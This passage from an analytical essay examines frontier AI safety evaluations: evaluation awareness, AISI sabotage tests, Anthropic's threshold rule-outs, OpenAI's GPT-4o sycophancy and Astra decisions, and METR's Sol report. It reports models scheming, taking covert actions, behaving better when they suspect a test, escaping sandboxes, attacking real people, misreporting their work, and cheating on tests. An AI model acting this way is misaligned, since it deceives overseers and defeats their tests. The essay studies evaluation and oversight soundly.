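| 90%, at random | 39% | 6.3% |
| All | 0% | 10% |

The middle row is optimistic because suspicion is unlikely to be spread randomly across tests. The same giveaway, such as an implausibly convenient tool, may appear throughout a set of tests, which would put the tester closer to the bottom row.

The assumption that models behave better when they suspect a test has some experimental support. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of the company's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The effect is large enough to matter, but o3 still took covert actions in nearly a fifth of cases with the inserted passages. If o3 had taken none in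 a test it could recognise, that would therefore still have been some evidence that it behaves well.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite pattern. Models that reasoned a lot about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But a ranking can't rule out danger, because a developer can know that its new model is better than the last one without knowing whether either is safe. And if awareness of being tested can push results in both directions, nobody can correct for it by discounting scores by a standard amount.

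Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because a model's belief that it is being tested can undermine a good result without excusing a bad one. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by getting malicious code into software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

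### How the UK institute measured recognition

AISI tried to make its tests harder to recognise as tests and to measure how well this worked. The case study by Souly and colleagues covers Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks such as generating training data to make another model less inclined to preserve itself. A model that objected to the goal could deliberately do the work badly without saying so.

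The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of task, whether the model had a user to talk to, and whether the research was on the model itself. They started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. They found that its scenarios were often unrealistic, so they inspected the traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and built an imitation of it.

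The researchers next tried to separate suspicion of fake surroundings from suspicion of the task itself. They took records of their colleagues' real work with Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran them through the imitation. They then asked models to tell the real conversations from the simulated ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, so the surroundings were fairly convincing. But the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, often pointing to the high stakes and sensitive subject matter.

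A more realistic test setting won't remove that second kind of suspicion. Souly and colleagues suggest that it may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models many tasks this sensitive. They add that it may not always matter, because a model given equally sensitive tasks in real use would be equally suspicious there, and the test would still represent its behaviour. This holds only if developers do give models such tasks, and if the model is no better at recognising the test than at recognising real use.

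The researchers found no sabotage by any of the models. An AI grader flagged some attempts, but every flagged case that a person reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 refused many of the tasks, which weakens the test because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

The study shows that a measure of awareness can easily mislead. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but AISI could not see its reasoning, where such remarks would most likely appear. The model playing the user could also rewind a conversation and try again when the tested model became suspicious. Counting only the final version would have hidden those suspicions, so the researchers also reported the average across all versions.

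AISI used similar measures on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in the three-day test that Anthropic published alongside Apollo's abstention.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Correctly chose which of two conversations was a test | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
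| Refused safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less than its predecessors but was better at recognising them. Anyone who relied on the first row would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The rates also depend heavily on the test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 11.4% of these interactions, less than half its rate in the case study, and Opus 4.6 seldom mentioned it in AISI's tests but often did in Apollo's. Apollo's difficulty may have come partly from its own scenarios. More realistic ones might have let Apollo reach a conclusion, although they would not have solved the problem of a model that recognises a test and does not mention it.

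### Claude Mythos 5.2

Nine months later, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The rise from 2.3% does not measure how fast awareness has grown, because the tests differ from those of February and considering the possibility is weaker than believing it. But at 96%, testers have almost no runs in which the model clearly took the situation to be real.

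Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. It said this made their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict, but still assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based partly on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use and studies of the model's internal workings. Its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers earlier models, uses a similar argument. That argument is based partly on the company's experience with previous models and its safeguards against misbehaviour, so it would still have some support if the tests turned out to be worth little. Anthropic listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

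Readers still need to know how much to discount the test results. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argued that Anthropic had given them little help. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of being tested had influenced a concrete choice. It found this influence in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

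How much to discount the test results for awareness could vary a great deal. Suppose testers see bad behaviour in 1% of all runs, awareness of being tested suppresses it completely, and the runs without awareness are typical of real use. If awareness affects 43% of runs, the rate in real use is about 1.8%. If it affects 96%, the rate is 25%. These assumptions are pessimistic, and the experiments on o3 suggest that the suppression is only partial. Still, a company that can measure awareness in 43% of transcripts could also publish what the model did in the other 57%.

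The same uncertainty applies to apparent progress. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave them tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Either better training or better recognition of the test would produce such a fall. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October over which of the two explained the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5.

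### Whether Apollo gains by calling its access inadequate

Three months after it declined to assess Opus 4.6, Apollo Research called for outside evaluators to have much deeper access to models. It wanted them to be able to see a model's full written reasoning, train the model further, test versions with fewer safeguards, and read its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. It also wanted them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested wherever the developer does so itself. More generally, Apollo proposed that evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

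As a prospective embedded evaluator, Apollo would benefit from such a change. In September 2026 it called existing external access "insufficient for meaningful safety assessments". It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher. A sceptic could say that Apollo has a reason to find its tests inconclusive, because each inconclusive result strengthens the case for the service it wants to provide. The February summary gives this view some support, since it cited the need for time and further experiments as the obstacle and did not mention access.

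Apollo nevertheless has specific reasons for wanting the access. A tester who reads only a model's words misses any awareness that the model does not express. When Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. The experiment on o3 also required Apollo to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary access does not allow. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer needs to establish four things: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests suggest it has no such tendency, that it never tried during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning if it did. Testing a finished model mainly addresses the second. Checking the others requires training records, internal logs and knowledge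 of the monitoring.

Others with different interests agree with Apollo about the problem. AISI, which is publicly funded, reached similar conclusions with its own tests. Anthropic, which would have preferred a favourable assessment, accepted that the engagement was inconclusive and itself reported high rates of unspoken awareness. Their agreement makes it unlikely that Apollo exaggerated the difficulty in February, but it is weaker support for Apollo's remedy. AISI made its tests considerably more realistic without using activations, and longer testing windows or more realistic scenarios might be easier to provide than outside access to a model's internals.

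Apollo could help to separate its two possible motives by publishing, before its next evaluation, the level of awareness at which it would abstain and the access that would allow it to proceed. If a developer provided that access and Apollo then asked for more, the commercial explanation would become more plausible. Apollo could also publish two verdicts, one reached with ordinary access and one with deeper access. Developers would have good grounds to refuse deeper access if the two rarely differed, but if the deeper tests often overturned clean results, the case for access would hold regardless of whether Apollo profited from it.

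Apollo's conduct as an embedded evaluator would also be informative. An organisation that had used inconclusive results mainly to bargain for access would have little reason to keep reporting them once it had that access, and more to lose by doing so.

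## How OpenAI and Anthropic handled their own inadequate tests

An outside evaluator can decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. The developer's staff may have as little confidence in the tests as the evaluator does. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published detailed accounts of such decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update despite some testers' unease. A week later, after withdrawing the update, it explained the gap in its tests. Anthropic described its doubts when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Opus 4.6 in 2026.

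### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT‑4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour could be a risk to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

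OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests measured its maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also had long conversations with the model, informally called "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

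OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' word alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

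The automated tests could barely detect sycophancy, if at all, and the user trial may have been misleading. OpenAI believes the sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result.

OpenAI weighed users' approval against testers' doubts, but the two could both be evidence of sycophancy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that 90% of those do well in a user trial, compared with 60% of other updates. A good trial result then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to 14%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about half of sycophantic updates and 15% of the others, whatever the trial found. Their unease then raises the chance from 14% to 36%.

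By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but praised the longer one of 2 May. There OpenAI said that the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests.

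OpenAI made this frank admission after users had seen the problem. Before the launch, it had no obvious place to publish a doubt. It had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, and it gave too little detail in the release notes about what had changed.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Previously, it had used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones.

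The first change matters most for testers who suspect a problem but have no measurements to show it. In April, OpenAI was going to release the update unless somebody could justify stopping it, and "it feels off" is a weak argument against favorable metrics. OpenAI did not say how many uneasy testers it would take to stop a launch under the new rule, so the decision still depends largely on who hears the objection.

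OpenAI did not mention a deadline or a competitor in its account, and the wish to ship a popular update may have been enough pressure. OpenAI could also withdraw the update within days, which made the mistake less harmful. Withdrawal is a poor remedy for a model that might help someone build a weapon, because that person may already have what they need.

### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold Anthropic could not rule out

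In May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, it was unsure about the model's weapons-related capabilities. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and matches them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. As Anthropic described the policy at the time, a model needed the next level of safeguards unless the company had determined that it was "sufficiently far below" the threshold, so an inconclusive test led to the same requirement as a test showing that the model had reached it.

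Anthropic applied level 3, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model needed it. Separate AI classifiers monitored users' prompts and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content. The company offered rewards to people who found ways past the classifiers. It also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the weights.

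These protections required some extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require level 3, but that the company had started preparing anyway because later models might. When the doubt about Opus 4 arose, Anthropic could therefore admit it without having to start building safeguards. It could also remove or adjust them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

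Anthropic ruled out the need for level 4 at the same time. Both conclusions may have been correct, but Anthropic had prepared for the one doubt it admitted.

### The automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, the question was whether Opus 4.6 had reached the next thresholds. One of them, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worries about this ability because it could speed up AI development until the company's methods of assessing risk no longer worked.

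Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out. A model that fails most of the tasks could not do an entry-level researcher's job, so failure is good evidence that it is below the threshold. But a pass is inconclusive, because the job involves weeks of loosely defined work that the model might still be unable to do. The table shows some of the scores Anthropic published.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6's best score |
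|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level program run faster | 100 times | 190 times, or 427 with an experimental set-up |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | 22 |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 66% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | Error of 5.86 |

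The model still failed two of the six, but Anthropic judged that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for a rule-out and said it would probably discontinue them. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already scored 0.604 on the research projects, so that test could no longer support a rule-out even then.

The first row also raises a question about elicitation. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 fell short of that speed-up in the standard set-up but easily exceeded it in the experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools might be holding the model back, so even a failed test might have reflected the limits of the tools more than those of the model.

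### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had exhausted its automated tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. It asked them whether it was more than 50% likely that improvements to Opus 4.6's tools and set-up could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of these five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. It found that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the result as 0 out of 16.

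Checking inconsistent answers is reasonable, but Anthropic described no similar check on the eleven people who had said no. If two of them had also misunderstood the question or changed their minds, the final count would have been two. When a company rechecks only the answers that could delay a release, any change in the count favours release. The people answering were also Anthropic employees, and they may have learned from a follow-up call which answer could delay the release.

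The question's 50% threshold is a more serious weakness. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would all have answered no. A survey meant to help rule out a capability should ask for each person's probability, so that readers can tell "almost certainly not" from "slightly less likely than not".

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many yes answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It said it would expect many yes answers, across most or all of its research areas, if a model had crossed it. Even five out of 16 might not have met that description, so the follow-up may not have changed the decision. But the follow-up did make the headline figure look firmer than the opinions behind it. Anthropic wrote in its summary that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job, then wrote in the next paragraph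 that some thought it could if given powerful enough tools.

The staff did give specific reasons to doubt the model's abilities. It had trouble revising plans after learning something new, and it lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic also looked at how employees used the model and found many real tasks it failed that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The conclusion was plausible, and Anthropic did not overstate it. It called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said the margin to the threshold was unclear. Readers can criticise the survey in this much detail only because Anthropic published the first set of answers along with the corrected one.

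### A biology test and a shortage of time

The rule-out for biological weapons depended more on experiments, though these also required judgement. In one trial, experts with doctorates, some of them helped by the model, wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had said an average below 4.5 failures would be an important warning. It lowered this threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and advice from experts. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, so the result was reassuring by either standard.

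The comparison with the previous model is harder to interpret. The group using Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6 failures, much closer to the old warning level than to the new one. Anthropic noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful in this trial, but acknowledged that the time limits could explain some of the difference, since the Opus 4.6 group had three days for the task and the Opus 4.5 group had four. The company judged that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but wrote that it still had "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out".

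Anthropic's testers also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic pointed out that a misaligned model could use such work to influence measurements of its own abilities. It also warned that as schedules remain tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Anthropic did not think the risk was significant in this case. It considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular if the model helped to run the tests that found no evidence. But AI assistance also helped Anthropic find faults. Using a new Claude-based review of the results, it discovered that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in part of one test. Staff had found the same problem in Opus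 4.5 by reading the records themselves.

Anthropic's remark about time pressure is useful because outsiders could not have learned about the pressure from the scores. The company did not say which tests were rushed or what staff would have done with another week, so readers can't tell how much to discount any particular result. Anthropic chose its own release date and could have given its testers the extra week.

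### Two ways a policy can treat doubt

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, a policy can require the developer to act as if it had, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did. Or the policy can let senior staff weigh the evidence and decide. In Anthropic's process, one team writes a report on the model's capabilities, a second team criticises it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

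The choice affects what it costs to admit doubt. Let *s* be the chance that an admission leads the developer to apply the safeguards, and let *C* be what they cost, including any delay. The expected price of the admission is then

*s* × *C*.

Suppose that a developer lacks the necessary safeguards, and that building them would delay a launch by two months at a cost of $50 million a month (invented figures). If the policy treats doubt as a threshold crossing, *s* is 1 and writing "we cannot rule this out" costs the developer $100 million. Testers will then be under heavy pressure to find the evidence sufficient. If leaders instead decide case by case and act on one doubt in five, the expected cost falls to $20 million. Testers can then write more freely, but four in five of the models in doubt are released without the safeguards.

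A developer can avoid this trade-off by reducing *C*. If it has already built the safeguards and they cost $5 million to run, it can apply them to every model it is unsure about, so admitting doubt costs $5 million. Opus 4 was roughly such a case, as was Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 was mixed. It formally judged the model to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold, although it could hardly have shown that an "unclear" margin was sufficient. But crossing that threshold would have required only level 3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote the argument anyway. It was also uncertain about biological weapons, but there it relied on its judgement and kept the model at level 3. It may have had better evidence in that case. Still, in both 2025 and 2026 Anthropic acted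 on the doubts that were easy to act on.

The written argument was Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 10 February 2026, shortly after the launch. Anthropic had promised such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying with its policy would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This is a sensible way to remove the penalty for reporting doubts, because a tester who does so creates no extra work for the company. Anthropic concluded that the risk of the model sabotaging an organisation's systems or decisions was "very low but not negligible".

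The report still depended on the difficult assessments. Its argument relied partly on the claim that Opus 4.6 had limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans, which is again a judgement about capability. It also relied on alignment tests that had found no dangerous goals, but the model's awareness of being tested weakens that evidence.

### What OpenAI did when it could not rule out a threshold

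Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the main duties apply once a model reaches a threshold, and the company's leaders have the final say. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* about its compliance with new laws in California and the European Union. The new document leaves the Preparedness Framework in place as the company's own approach to the most serious risks.

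On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert opinion. OpenAI acted as if Astra had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

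OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to research. The company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with affected work until it met the requirements. OpenAI was responding both to the doubt about Astra and to its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

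OpenAI accepted these delays days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue without slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were expected to sell shares to the public.

The doubt turned out to be justified. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after more tests, the company believed the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion before acting, staff would have worked with Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

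This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes make sacrifices to act on uncertainty. But the strong scores in the August tests already pointed towards danger, and the only open question was whether the model had reached the very top level. OpenAI had no such warning from the GPT-4o tests.

OpenAI's later rules might catch some such doubts. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public, and that the company requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If reviewers demand positive evidence, somebody has to follow up an inconclusive test. In August, OpenAI had also adopted a narrow, exact rule of this sort for its monitoring. When the system raises an alarm of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false,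 and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule leaves little room for argument, and pausing one activity is far less disruptive than missing a launch.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model also went ahead with tasks without permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in other ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users.

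OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The news came a day before its annual developer conference, so the company gave up a major launch when it would have attracted the most attention. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, which probably reduced the loss.

OpenAI's decision to stop a launch in September 2026, partly because of deception, is consistent with the rule it adopted after the GPT-4o update. In early 2025, its tests for deception seldom decided whether a launch went ahead. The Hugging Face break-in and public scrutiny may have influenced the decision more than the rule did, but OpenAI has not said how much each contributed.

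GPT-6.1 Astra's results, however, were bad rather than inconclusive. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that, according to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Staff who wanted to stop the launch could point to specific failures and a comparison that any executive would understand. If the tests had been too easy to separate the two models, both would have scored well, and they would have had to argue for cancelling an October launch over what the tests might have missed.

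## METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's right to block it

On 26 June 2026, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was then previewing to a small group of partners. METR said plainly that it had tried to measure the model's ability and failed because the model cheated too often. It then judged the model to be below OpenAI's highest danger level based on other evidence, much of which OpenAI had supplied. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

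### How cheating broke the time horizon

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times people on most of its tasks and estimates the rest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model then attempts each task six times, and staff and software search the runs for cheating. In the curve that METR fits to the results, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

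1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the time horizon, where the chance is 50%, and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR has few tasks long enough for the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

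GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its usual agent set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. It also submitted interim work containing exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
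| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out avoided both assumptions but left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

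A simplified example shows how a few runs can make such a difference. Suppose a model attempts five 16-hour tasks six times each, and *β* is 0.6, close to what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply. If the model succeeds in 13 of the 30 runs, its time horizon is about 10 hours. If METR counts another 12 runs as successes, the time horizon jumps to about 234 hours. The success rate on the longest tasks is then so high that the curve reaches 50% only far beyond them, where METR has no tasks to check it. (METR's real calculation uses all the tasks and estimates *β* as well.)

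Cheating had affected METR's estimates much less when models were weaker. In November 2025, METR found 14 cheating runs among 385 by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and counting them differently changed the time horizon by a factor of only 1.4. For Sol the factor was at least 24. METR did not publish Sol's cheating rate, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase came from extra cheating and how much from the shortage of long tasks.

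METR already knew about the shortage. In March, METR (2026) had examined how much its results depended on choices in the analysis. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the time horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 35%. Sol's result would therefore have been uncertain even if the model had never cheated, though probably not by a factor of 24. The problem has continued since Sol. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

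METR might have gotten a usable measurement by rewording its tasks, since it believes that prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats. The UK AI Security Institute saw Sol attempt to cheat in 12% of its cybersecurity runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5, so Sol does not have the highest cheating rate on every test. But an ordinary time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and a second attempt could have taken just as long.

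### The conclusion METR reached anyway

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

METR kept this conclusion separate from the failed measurement. It reported all three figures, rejected them, and then named the evidence it was using instead. If it had printed only the 11.3-hour time horizon from its usual method, readers could easily have thought that figure supported the conclusion.

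METR explains in detail why the measurement failed. The evidence it used instead is harder to assess because METR did not name OpenAI's benchmarks or give the scores, so readers have to trust METR that this evidence was sufficient.

The trend is weak evidence about any single model. METR's 2025 report gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and cited two estimates of how fast time horizons double, every seven months and every four. At those rates, a typical successor would reach somewhere between 5 and 10 hours by late June 2026. That is a reasonable guess about Sol before any testing, but METR needed the test to find out whether Sol had departed from the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) similarly found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human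 completion times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Comparing Sol with the state of the art is also difficult. The leading model METR had measured was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR's estimate for it, 16 hours or more, was already in the range METR calls unreliable.

METR also could not reuse for Sol an argument it had made in 2025. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it judged the risk of an AI takeover to be very low for the next six months, partly because even a pessimistic projection kept the time horizon of OpenAI's models below 20 hours. METR considered this level too low for catastrophe, though it did not claim that a model would become dangerous on reaching it. Two of the three estimates for Sol are above 20 hours, and the interval around the lowest one extends to 40. METR therefore could not show that Sol's time horizon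 was below the 20-hour level, and it did not propose a new one.

METR claimed less for Sol than for earlier models. In August 2025 it had concluded that GPT-5 was also unlikely to be capable of "rogue replication", which means acquiring computing resources and keeping itself running outside human control. It had also expected its conclusions to hold for some further development. METR's report on Sol contains neither claim. A narrower conclusion suits weaker evidence, but METR did not point out the change or say how confident it was. When METR wrote "We do not believe" that the model meets a threshold, it could have meant that it had ruled this out, or only that it had seen no good reason to think the model did.

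METR was probably right about the Critical threshold. OpenAI ranked Sol below even the lower threshold, High, for self-improvement, and reported that Sol solved only some of 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach High. METR addressed only the Critical threshold and did not endorse OpenAI's placement of Sol below High, but a hurried reader could easily think it supported both conclusions.

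METR's view of the cheating is more open to dispute. METR took some reassurance from it, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misbehaviour inside the company and so would probably also catch worse tendencies. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* contrasted this with Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. As with Claude Opus 4.6, though, fewer mentions need not mean less awareness. Catching clumsy cheats is only weak evidence that a company would catch careful ones. METR partly conceded this, warning that further training might teach models to evade monitoring and that a traditional test before release could not check for this.

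### OpenAI's version of the result

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, summarised METR's findings. It reported that METR had detected an unusually high rate of cheating, and it included METR's main admission, that it did not consider the result robust. It also disclosed that METR had relied on evaluation results and incident reports from OpenAI, and it linked to METR's full report.

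OpenAI printed none of the three figures, so its readers did not learn how badly the measurement had failed. For GPT-5, OpenAI had printed METR's time horizon of 2 hours 15 minutes, its 95% interval and o3's figure for comparison. Developers have good reason to leave out numbers that the evaluator has disowned, and quoting 11.3 hours alone would have been worse than printing none of them. But the spread from 11.3 to more than 270 hours was METR's best evidence that the measurement had failed, and OpenAI could have printed it with METR's warning.

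OpenAI also suggested, alongside METR's finding, that the cheating might reflect improved instruction following and training for persistence. That may be correct, but it makes the cheating sound like a side effect of progress. The summary does not mention the non-disclosure agreement or OpenAI's right to approve METR's text, so someone who read only the summary would not know that METR's evaluation came with these conditions.

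### What OpenAI could have blocked

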